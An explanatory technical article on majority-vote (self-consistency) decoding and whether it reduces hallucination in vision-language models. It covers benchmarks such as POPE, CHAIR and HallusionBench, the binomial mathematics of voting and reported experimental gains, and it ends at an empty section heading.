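# Self-consistency decoding and hallucination in multimodal models

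## Hallucination in vision-language models and how it is measured

Self-consistency decoding, or majority voting, is a method for getting more reliable answers from a language model by sampling several answers to the same question and returning the most frequent one. Researchers first used it on reasoning problems in text and have since tried it on vision-language models (VLMs), hoping to reduce hallucination. VLMs are language models that also take images or video as input. A hallucination here is any output that the image or video does not support, such as a mention of a fork when there is none on the table.

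Another remedy, contrastive decoding, changes the model's probabilities before it draws an answer, by comparing the real input with a degraded or altered one. Voting acts on finished answers, so the gains from the two methods might add up. Voting usually helps a little, and the evidence that it adds to contrastive decoding is promising but very limited. *MACD* (Xiao and Zhou, 2026) reports the only known test that compares using neither method, each one alone, and both together. It used a small open model and questions about events in video. Accuracy was 42% with a single answer per question, 44% with voting, 42% with the paper's contrastive method alone, and 50% with both. The paper gives neither the number of questions nor the number of answers per vote. All four figures are even whole percentages, which would fit a test of as few as 50 questions, where a gain of eight points is four answers.

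### From an image to an answer

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual structure of a VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, an alignment network converts the features into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the question. For video, the encoder processes several frames from the clip.

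The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step. Each token's probability depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities.

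Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a plate of broccoli with no fork in it and asked, "Is there a fork in the image?" If the model gives "Yes" a logit of 2.0, "No" a logit of 1.6, and every other token a far lower one, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 60% for "Yes" and 40% for "No".

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and the alternative 40%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it answers "Yes" every time. It may not find the most probable text overall, because it can miss a likely continuation that begins with a less likely token, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. Temperature sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it answers "Yes" in about six runs out of ten. A temperature of 0.5 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and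 a temperature of 2 changes it to 55% and 45%, but "Yes" remains more probable at every temperature.

Many models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. One sampled text might list what is on the plate and end in "No", while another begins by describing a table laid for dinner and ends in "Yes". The share of "Yes" among final answers depends on all the reasoning texts the model might produce, but greedy decoding produces only one of them.

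### Errors that vary and errors that recur

In the fork example, a single sample is right four times in ten, but a vote over many samples will almost certainly return the wrong answer, "Yes". If the two logits were swapped, single samples would still be wrong four times in ten, but the vote would nearly always be right. The outcome of a vote therefore depends less on how often the model errs than on whether the wrong answer is more probable. Voting can correct errors that change from sample to sample, but not systematic errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one.

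Systematic errors in VLMs often come from the language prior, the model's tendency to give the answer that its text training makes likely, whatever the image shows. Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, made this measurable by computing the next-token probabilities twice, once with the image (p) and once without it (q), and taking the distance between them. Their main measure is the Hellinger distance:

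H(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance between the model's output distributions with and without the image is 0 when the image makes no difference and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. In one example, a caption has reached "a kitchen with an oven, a", and the model gives "fridge", which the text alone suggests, a higher probability than "toaster", which is in the picture. A small distance is not itself an error, since the image is not needed to complete "peanut bu".

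Favero and colleagues also found that in captions from LLaVA, an early open VLM, the distance shrinks and invented objects become more common as the text grows. These trends are consistent with the image's influence fading, but do not prove it. Length is not the only cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues found that invented objects appeared earlier in the response when they cropped the images or added two descriptive sentences to the prompt. They attribute this to the model having little left to describe and adding things that usually appear in similar scenes.

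*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that captioned a photograph "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. Given only the preceding words, a language model ranked "fork" first, then "spoon" and "bowl". An image classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Among the captioning systems tested, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the language model's predictions. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision-language models from 2023, where between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent of the 80 object types in their image collection.

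If the prior causes an error, the error should recur when the model answers again. Zheng and colleagues gave three VLMs five different prompts for each of 500 images and checked which invented objects recurred. On average, only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. This is indirect evidence about voting, because the prompts differed in wording, whereas a vote normally repeats one prompt. Counting mentions also gives more weight to objects that recur. Even so, much of what these models invented recurred across different prompts.

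### Benchmarks for images

**CHAIR** (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) measures invented objects in captions. Rohrbach and colleagues built it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms such as "player" to one of COCO's 80 object types, and checks each against the image's labels and the captions that people wrote for it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

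- CHAIRi is the number of invented objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned.
- CHAIRs is the number of captions with at least one invented object divided by the number of all captions.

CHAIR has no fixed set of questions. A common procedure is to have the model caption 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set, with up to 512 tokens per caption. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows this procedure. The prompt asks for detail. For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses "Please help me describe the image in detail."

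The wording of the prompt affects CHAIR scores considerably. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". CHAIR also favors short captions because it does not penalize omissions. InstructBLIP, another 2023 VLM, scored 3.4% on the second prompt, with captions about a twelfth as long as LLaVA's. A method that lowers CHAIR scores has therefore reduced hallucination only if the captions still contain about as much information as before.

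Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to address these problems. It replaces the caption with yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. There are six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three settings: random, popular (the most frequent objects in the collection) and adversarial (the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture). Each setting has 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version that later papers often use, with 27,000 questions covering the same three settings on three image collections.

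The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of 66.7. LLaVA came close to doing so, answering "yes" to 95% to 99% of questions and scoring between 67 and 69. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will keep an F1 near 66.7 however the question is worded. This weakens one of the arguments for POPE, which is Li and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's F1 hardly changed over four wordings while its CHAIR score changed a lot. The differences between settings are more informative. InstructBLIP's F1 fell from 89.3 on random objects to 78.5 on adversarial ones, as one would expect if familiar combinations of objects cause the errors.

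**HallusionBench** (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answer changes when the image does. It contains 165 original images, 181 edited versions of them, and 1,129 yes/no questions. Of the questions, 591 make no sense without an image. The other 538 concern charts, tables, maps and text in images, where a model might already know the answer, and 178 of these come with no image. One edited map swaps Delaware and Arizona, but OpenAI's GPT-4V gave the same answer as it had for the original map when asked which state lay farthest north.

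The benchmark has three accuracy scores. The first is the share of individual questions answered correctly. Figure accuracy gives credit only when the model answers every question about an image correctly, and question-pair accuracy only when it answers a question correctly for every version of the image. When people graded the answers, GPT-4V scored 67.6% on individual questions and 31.4% on question pairs, where random guessing gets 15.6%. For most models, Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader and averaged three runs because its grades varied.

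HallusionBench sorts failures into "language hallucination", where the answer comes from stored knowledge or assumption, and "visual illusion", where the model misreads the picture. For GPT-4V, 22% of failures were language hallucination, 46% were visual illusion, and 32% were mixed or uncertain. Visual misreading is therefore another possible source of systematic error, alongside the language prior. For example, a model that misjudges the length of two lines may well misjudge it in every sample.

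**ViLP** isolates the language prior more directly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, wrote 300 questions with three images each. One image matches the answer the words suggest, and the other two, made with image generators, contradict it. For example, most people asked for the tall animal with the longest neck think of a giraffe, but the picture may show an elephant or a camel. This gives 300 prior-aligned and 600 image-aligned answers, each a single word, and the benchmark reports accuracy on the two groups separately. In the standard version, a sentence before the question also suggests the expected answer.

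Without any images, GPT-4o got 92% of the prior-aligned answers and none of the image-aligned ones, which confirms that the design works. With the images, it got 91% of the prior-aligned answers and 66% of the image-aligned ones, while people got 98% of the image-aligned ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 71% and 30%, respectively. The language prior would produce this kind of drop between the groups, and a method that strengthens the image's influence should raise accuracy on the image-aligned group. However, some of the lowest scores result from answers in the wrong format. One large model got under 2% because it often wrote an analysis when the prompt asked for one word.

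### EventHallusion and its size

In video, models can hallucinate events as well as objects. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with mostly short clips in three groups. "Entire" clips show a rare event throughout, such as a car standing on a zebra crossing while pedestrians stand in the traffic lane. "Mix" clips combine common and rare events. "Misleading" clips show ordinary events but are paired with questions about an event that did not happen, so the right answer is "no". The model answers yes/no questions about all three groups and must also describe the Entire and Mix clips in detail. A program scores the yes/no answers by their first word, and GPT-4o judges whether each description matches the true event. The benchmark reports accuracy for both tasks.

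The benchmark has 711 questions. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) divides them into 409 yes/no questions and 302 description questions. The percentages Zhang and colleagues report fit a further split of the yes/no questions into 114 Entire, 193 Mix and 102 Misleading. The original paper reports 400 videos, and the later count is 397. Papers also differ in how much of the benchmark they run. In a speed experiment, Xiao and Zhou call 193 items the "full" test set, but these may be only the Mix questions, since that group is the same size.

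Scores depend on which part a paper uses. GPT-4o answered 92% of the yes/no questions correctly, but only 48% of its descriptions passed. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model, the figures were 65% and 6%. A yes/no question names the event to look for and gives a guess an even chance of being right, whereas a model writing a description has to find the event unprompted.

### Which answers a vote can count

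Voting works only if sampled answers can be matched with one another. This is easy for the yes/no questions in POPE and EventHallusion, where the first word of the response is usually enough. If a model writes a chain of thought, the vote should count only the final answer. HallusionBench is nearly as simple, but its graders allow for unclear answers, and whoever runs the vote must decide whether to drop these or count them as a third option. ViLP's single-word answers also work once a program has merged synonyms and plurals, using lists that Luo and colleagues supply. In each case, the vote selects one answer per question and image, and scores such as question-pair accuracy are calculated afterwards.

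Voting on identical answers does not work for CHAIR captions or EventHallusion's 302 descriptions, because two sampled descriptions of the same scene will almost never share their exact wording, so each would receive one vote. To use agreement, a method has to break the descriptions into smaller claims, such as the objects they mention, or pick the description most similar to the rest.

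## How majority voting over sampled answers works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting as a replacement for greedy decoding on problems that take several steps of reasoning. It needs no further training and no second model. For each question, the procedure is:

1. Prompt the model to write a chain of thought before its answer, and sample k responses independently.
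2. Extract the final answer from each response. Wang and colleagues had the model end with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after those words.
3. Convert equivalent answers to one form. In *RoiRL* (2025), for example, an algebra program counts 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

If aᵢ is the final answer in response i, the vote returns

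â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if response i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. One example in the 2022 paper is about a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's language model PaLM-540B subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reasoned in different ways and both reached the right answer, 25.

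The count ignores the reasoning, so responses that reach the same answer by different routes support each other. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, express this by summing over every reasoning text z that the model might write for a prompt x:

m(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Here m(a | x) is the total probability of the answer a. An answer's share of the votes estimates m, and the estimate improves as k grows. Voting is therefore a way to find the most probable answer, which may differ from the answer in the most probable response.

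Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork in a picture. It starts by describing the table 60% of the time and the plate 40% of the time. It then answers "Yes" in 65% of cases after describing the table, and in 10% after describing the plate. The most probable response describes the table and ends in "Yes" (0.6 × 0.65 = 39%). Responses that describe the plate and end in "Yes" add only 4% (0.4 × 0.10), so the total for "Yes" is 43%, and a majority vote over many samples returns "No".

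### Results on text

Wang and colleagues tested voting on language models with 20 to 540 billion parameters. They sampled 40 responses per question, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with greedy decoding. Both methods used a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, it improved from 75.3% to 81.6%. The smallest model, UL2-20B, gained much less, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and from 53.3% to 54.9% on StrategyQA. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain.

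The gain also depended on how much the model wrote. LaMDA-137B, another Google model, improved from 17.1% to 27.7% on GSM8K when it reasoned in sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it wrote bare equations. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the equations being short, which leaves less room for the samples to differ. The much lower starting accuracy may also have contributed.

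Results from a newer model fit this pattern. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, compared greedy decoding with a vote over 50 samples on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Voting raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 87.5% to 89.4% on GSM8K. On ROCStories, a test built on short everyday stories, they capped responses at 64 tokens, and accuracy went from 65.2% to 65.3%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

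### When a vote helps

For a yes/no question, let q be the probability that one sample is right, and assume that the samples are independent. With an odd number of samples, the vote is right when more than half of them are right. The probability of this is

P(k, q) = Σⱼ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k samples are right. With five samples, the sum has one term each for three, four and five right answers:

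P(5, q) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If q is 0.6, this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so the vote raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 68%. If q is 0.4, the same formula gives 0.317, so the vote lowers it from 40% to 32%. Larger votes push further in the same direction:

| One sample | 5 samples | 11 samples | 21 samples | 41 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
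| 55% | 59% | 63% | 68% | 74% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Voting uses no information about which answer is right. It makes the model more likely to return whichever answer it already favors. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact effect of adding two samples to an odd number k. The extra pair can change the result only if the vote was decided by a single sample, and the change in accuracy is

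C(k, (k+1)/2) · [q(1 − q)]^((k+1)/2) · (2q − 1)

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below one half, so for any one question, more samples either always help or always hurt.

A benchmark contains both questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, so its average accuracy can rise and then fall as more samples are added. In one of Liu's examples, single samples are right 90% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Accuracy is 75% with one sample, peaks at about 79% with five, and then falls towards 70%, the share of questions on which single samples are usually right.

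Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a test of two small language models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the problems, respectively. The averages still rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses.

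With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the samples. An answer that appears in only 20% of samples still wins if the other samples all disagree with one another (*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, 2025). In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined 256 responses from a small Llama model to each MATH-500 problem. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. On yes/no benchmarks such as POPE, the right answer needs more than half of the samples, because every wrong sample is a vote for the same wrong answer. This is one reason to expect smaller gains from voting on these benchmarks than on math problems.

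### Voting compared with greedy decoding

When a model answers in one token and writes no reasoning, a majority vote over many samples returns the same answer as greedy decoding. The share of samples that contain each token approaches that token's probability, so the vote picks the most probable token, which greedy decoding returns in a single pass. Changing the temperature does not change the result, because the most probable word keeps the largest share under every common sampling scheme, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A small exception occurs when the program that reads the answers counts several tokens as the same answer. If "No" has a probability of 40%, "Yes" 35% and "yes" 25%, greedy decoding returns "No", but the vote returns "yes" with 60% of the samples.

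For one-token answers, voting can beat a single random sample without beating greedy decoding. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60%. One sample is right 60% of the time and a vote of five is right 68% of the time, but greedy decoding is right every time, with a fifth of the compute. One sample at a temperature of 0.5 would be right 69% of the time, about as often as the vote. In this case, voting only removes some of the randomness that sampling added.

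A vote over a few samples can also beat greedy decoding by luck. If the questions in Liu's example had one-token answers, greedy decoding would score 70%, compared with 79% for a vote of five. The vote would get some questions right where the model slightly favors the wrong answer, because most of the five samples would sometimes be correct by chance. Taking more samples would remove this advantage.

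With a chain of thought, greedy decoding and voting are no longer equivalent, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning while a vote draws on many. In the example of the table and the plate, greedy decoding describes the table, the more likely start, and then answers "Yes". A large vote returns "No", because "No" has the higher total probability. Greedy decoding can also be right when the vote is wrong, if most other reasoning does not lead to the right answer. Dufour and colleagues note that an image classifier outputs a single class, so a vote has no such variety to draw on. The same should hold for a VLM that answers "Yes" or "No" directly.

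Even with a chain of thought, the choice of baseline can decide whether voting seems to help. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) compares greedy decoding, single samples and votes over eight samples on 30 problems from a 2025 math competition. For a Qwen-2.5 model, single samples averaged 12.5%, while voting and greedy decoding both scored 16.7%. For a DeepSeek-R1 model, single samples averaged 32.5%, voting scored 40.0% and greedy decoding scored 23.3%. Voting beat single samples for both models, but it beat greedy decoding only for DeepSeek-R1. With 30 problems, one more right answer adds 3.3 points, so these figures are illustrative rather than precise.

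### Temperature, number of samples and ties

At a temperature of zero, all samples are identical, so a vote adds nothing. Temperatures above 1 can degrade the text enough to make the vote less accurate, according to *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024). Between these extremes, temperature affects one-token answers only by changing how many samples the vote needs to settle on an answer. With a chain of thought, it also changes the probability of each line of reasoning, so it can change which answer is most probable.

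In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature on math problems lowered single-sample accuracy but raised the accuracy of very large votes, which often peaked near a temperature of 1. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better, because a small vote often misses the model's most likely answer when the samples are widely spread. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) reports that lowering the temperature to 0.6 improved single samples but reduced the gain from voting. A large gain over a single sample may therefore be partly due to a temperature at which single samples do badly.

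Majority voting needs more samples when the model's most common answer is only slightly more frequent than the alternatives. By the binomial formula, a yes/no vote needs about 65 samples to return the more common answer 95% of the time if the model gives that answer 60% of the time, and about 270 if it gives it 55% of the time. In experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, going from 10 to 40 samples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems from 31.4% to 36.5%, averaged over ten temperatures. For the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.4%.

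On yes/no questions, an even number of samples is no more accurate than the odd number just below it, because votes can tie. With two samples and a coin flip to break ties, the chance of a right answer is q² + q(1 − q) = q, the same as with one sample. Liu proves this holds generally, so four samples do no better than three and six no better than five. Some implementations break ties at random, as in *RoiRL*, and others take the tied answer that appeared first, as in Mehta's (2026) *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*. Neither rule favors "yes" or "no", since in a tie either answer is equally likely to have come first. A rule that always resolved ties as "no" would lower the share of "yes" answers and could change the score on a benchmark like POPE without any change in the model.

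### Samples that share a cause

The binomial formula assumes that, for a given question, one wrong sample does not make the next more likely to be wrong. This is a good approximation when the same model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Bay and Yearick compared five runs of a small Llama model on the 500 problems in MATH-500. After accounting for differences in problem difficulty, they found a correlation between attempts of about 0.0007, where 1 means that all attempts in a run are right or wrong together.

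Samples become correlated when they depend on a shared random step. Suppose a system writes one description of an image and then samples every answer from that description. If each answer is right 70% of the time with 80% of descriptions, but only 30% of the time with the other 20%, single-sample accuracy is 62%. Voting can raise it to 80% but no further, because the vote settles on the wrong answer when the description is poor. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that the error rate of a large vote approaches the probability that the shared step leaves samples wrong more often than right. If the shared step never does this, correlation only makes accuracy improve more slowly as samples are added. The vote shares from k samples are then about as stable as those from k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent samples, where ρ is the correlation between two samples. When ρ is 0.1, the equivalent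 number of independent samples stays below ten, however large k is.

### Systematic errors

Taking more samples does not correct a systematic error, because a large vote selects the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bay and Yearick conclude that as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. For the small Llama model on MATH-500, this limit was 45%, and voting came close to it with about 64 samples.

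The correct answer is often among the samples even when the vote fails. On a yes/no question where each sample is correct 40% of the time, 41 samples will almost certainly include a correct one, but the vote is correct only 10% of the time. Bay and Yearick found the same gap in an existing set of up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Practically every problem had at least one correct sample, but the vote was correct on only 87% of them. Unlike more voting, a reliable way to check answers could recover most of the difference.

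In a typical VLM, all k samples start from the same image features, so if the encoder has lost a small object, none of the samples can recover it from the image.

Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers with more agreement among the samples were more often right, and they suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. But agreement can be misleading, because a systematic error can also produce strong agreement, as Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They suggest that stronger models may be more prone to this because their guesses are less random, although they did not test that explanation directly.

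### Whether the reasoning improves

The answer that wins a vote may still rest on wrong reasoning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, two sampled responses correctly conclude that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of them relies on population figures that are not exactly right. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) describes a test on logic problems in which the whole proof had to be valid. It used 40 samples per problem and selected the proof with the highest total score, with each sample's score based on its probability. Accuracy was 56%, compared with 54.5% for greedy decoding, which is not a significant difference on 100 problems. In the failures the researchers inspected, the model gave the wrong proof a higher total probability than the right one, so this was again a systematic error.

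Mehta tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. The study asked four models from 2025 to solve 100 GSM8K problems, first with reasoning and then giving only the answer. If the two answers differed, the reasoning counted as "faithful". With five samples, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89. That rise is hard to attribute to voting, because the score is an average over individual responses, and drawing more responses from the same model with the same settings should not change their average much. The test also counts reasoning as unfaithful whenever the model could have solved the problem without it. Neither study is good evidence that voting improves reasoning.

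## Measured gains from voting on hallucination benchmarks

In the largest test of voting on a hallucination benchmark, a majority vote over chains of thought scored on average about two points higher than a direct answer. Most of that gain came from the reasoning, and the vote added about half a point.

The apparent gain from voting depends on the baseline. Comparing a vote over chains of thought with a direct answer, which contains no reasoning, measures the effects of reasoning and voting together. Comparing the vote with a single chain of thought isolates the effect of voting. The gain also depends on whether that single chain is decoded greedily or sampled.

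### HallusionBench

In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested 13 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For each vote, they sampled ten chains of thought at a temperature of 0.8. They used greedy decoding for the direct answers and the single chains of thought. The results therefore show whether voting beats greedy decoding, but not how much it improves on one random sample.

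The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench in percent. The last two columns show the change from a direct answer to one chain of thought, and from one chain of thought to the vote.

| Model | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote of 10 | Change from reasoning | Change from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 62.04 | 69.51 | 69.19 | +7.47 | −0.32 |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 67.93 | 70.77 | 71.50 | +2.84 | +0.73 |
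| InternVL-3.5-8B | 70.77 | 71.71 | 71.61 | +0.94 | −0.10 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 72.66 | 74.24 | 74.24 | +1.58 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63.72 | 69.93 | 71.08 | +6.21 | +1.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.66 | 75.50 | 74.97 | +4.84 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.98 | 76.55 | 75.71 | +3.57 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.76 | 78.13 | 77.71 | +3.37 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.03 | 69.61 | 71.08 | −2.42 | +1.47 |
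| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.35 | 70.77 | 71.50 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.97 | 72.98 | 72.98 | −1.99 | 0.00 |
| Molmo2-4B | 68.56 | 66.88 | 70.24 | −1.68 | +3.36 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.24 | 66.98 | 68.87 | −1.26 | +1.89 |

The scores are consistent with a test of 951 questions, the number left in HallusionBench after removing the 178 that have no image. One percentage point is therefore about ten questions. InternVL-3.5-4B got 34 more questions right with voting than with direct answers, but it got 27 more right with just a single chain of thought. InternVL-3.5-2B got three fewer right with voting than with a single chain of thought.

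Across the 13 models, reasoning raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and voting added another 0.5. The vote beat a single chain of thought for six models, tied for two and did worse for five. Many of these differences could be due to chance. If only one of the two methods is right on a tenth of the questions, chance would typically produce a difference of about one point. The 3.4-point gain for Molmo2-4B is less likely to be due to chance.

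Voting raised scores by an average of 1.7 points for the four models that did worse with a chain of thought than with a direct answer, and by less than 0.1 points for the other nine. Part of this difference may be chance, because an unluckily low score for the single chain of thought would make reasoning look harmful and also inflate the gain from voting.

Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most from extra computation. On HallusionBench, this holds for reasoning, which added 6.2 points for the smallest Qwen3-VL model and 3.4 for the largest. It doesn't clearly hold for voting, which had an effect close to zero for all but the smallest model.

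Voting also took much longer. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 0.1 seconds for a direct answer, 5.9 seconds for one chain of thought and 44.8 seconds for a vote across the study's main benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-32B took 0.2 seconds with direct answers and scored 74.76% on HallusionBench, almost matching the smaller model's 74.97% with voting, but it requires far more memory.

The same models gained more from voting on WeMath, a set of multiple-choice math problems with images. There, voting beat a single chain of thought for all 13 models, by 3.3 points on average. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy was 35.46% with a direct answer, 55.92% with one chain of thought and 64.25% with voting. One likely reason is that WeMath questions have several wrong options for incorrect votes to split among, while HallusionBench questions have only one.

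The gain from voting may also depend on how much useful reasoning the responses contain. When the researchers cut responses off at 300 tokens instead of 1,024, voting scores on WeMath fell by 4.6 to 10.5 points across the five models with results, while scores on HallusionBench changed by no more than 1.2 points. If the extra text rarely affects the answer, it will rarely lead to different answers across samples.

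### When reasoning makes the answer worse

RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding in everyday scenes, which usually requires looking closely rather than reasoning in several steps. InternVL-3.5-4B got 66.01% of the questions right with direct answers but only 51.63% with a chain of thought. Voting did not recover the lost accuracy, scoring 50.20%, which suggests that many of the errors were systematic.

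RealWorldQA was the worst case. A single chain of thought was less accurate than direct answering for 12 of the 13 models, and the average loss across all 13 was 4.4 points. Voting recovered about half of that loss. It beat a single chain of thought for 12 models but beat direct answering for only six. InternVL-3.5-8B, for example, scored 64.18% with direct answers, 54.64% with one chain of thought and 56.73% with voting.

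Voting did better on A-OKVQA, which Sammani and colleagues also treat as a test of perception. It beat a single chain of thought for all nine models tested and a direct answer for six of them, though never by more than 2.4 points. Voting can therefore help on questions about what is in an image, but a direct answer is sometimes more accurate and takes less compute.

Sammani and colleagues suggest that long reasoning does harm because the model takes in the image early and then relies increasingly on its own text. They tested this by deleting the image from the model's working memory partway through a response. Deleting it early clearly reduced accuracy, but deleting it after about 200 tokens had almost no effect. An early misreading could therefore go uncorrected, although the experiment does not show how often the early reading is wrong.

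LLaVA-OneVision-7B and SmolVLM2-2.2B often answered immediately even when prompted to think step by step. Voting on such answers mostly gives the same result as greedy decoding.

### Direct answers and correlated samples

In *Diversity Matters*, Tong, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared voting with and without reasoning on seven open VLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 16 samples per question on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover mathematics, diagrams and general visual reasoning but are not designed to measure hallucination.

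With direct answers, voting usually improved on greedy decoding by less than one point, because the samples were nearly identical. With a chain of thought, voting improved on a single response by 2 to 4 points on average. Selecting the longest response did not give a consistent gain, and neither did selecting the one with the most phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check".

Tong and colleagues attribute the small gains from voting to correlation between samples. Let Z and Z′ be 1 if two samples for the same question are right and 0 if they are wrong, and let p be single-sample accuracy. The correlation is

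ρ = (E[ZZ′] − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where E[ZZ′] is the probability that both samples are right. Their proof, which Tong and colleagues set out in an earlier version of the paper, uses a simple model of this correlation. With probability ρ, all the samples are copies of one answer, and otherwise they are independent. Voting helps only in the second case, so

gain = (1 − ρ)(A − p)

where A is the accuracy of a vote over independent samples. For five samples that are each right 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.7 shrinks the gain from about 8 points to 2.5.

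The measured results broadly follow this pattern, as models with higher correlations gained less from voting. The average correlation for the seven models was roughly between 0.5 and 0.9. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Llama-3.2-11B gained more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-12B, whose answers varied less. The relationship was weak or even reversed on MathVision, a set of hard math problems on which the models averaged about 30%. Tong and colleagues attribute this to guessing.

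However, this correlation rises both when samples influence each other and when some questions are much easier than others. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has a correlation of 1, even if it draws every sample independently. This is why the values here can be so much higher than the near-zero correlation Bay and Yearick found after accounting for question difficulty.

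The formula can also predict a gain where voting lowers accuracy. Suppose samples are right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes/no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Single-sample accuracy is 60% and the correlation is 0.375, so the formula predicts that a very large vote will be right 85% of the time. It will actually be right 50% of the time, because the majority answer will be wrong on every question in the harder half.

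### Pooling answers from several models

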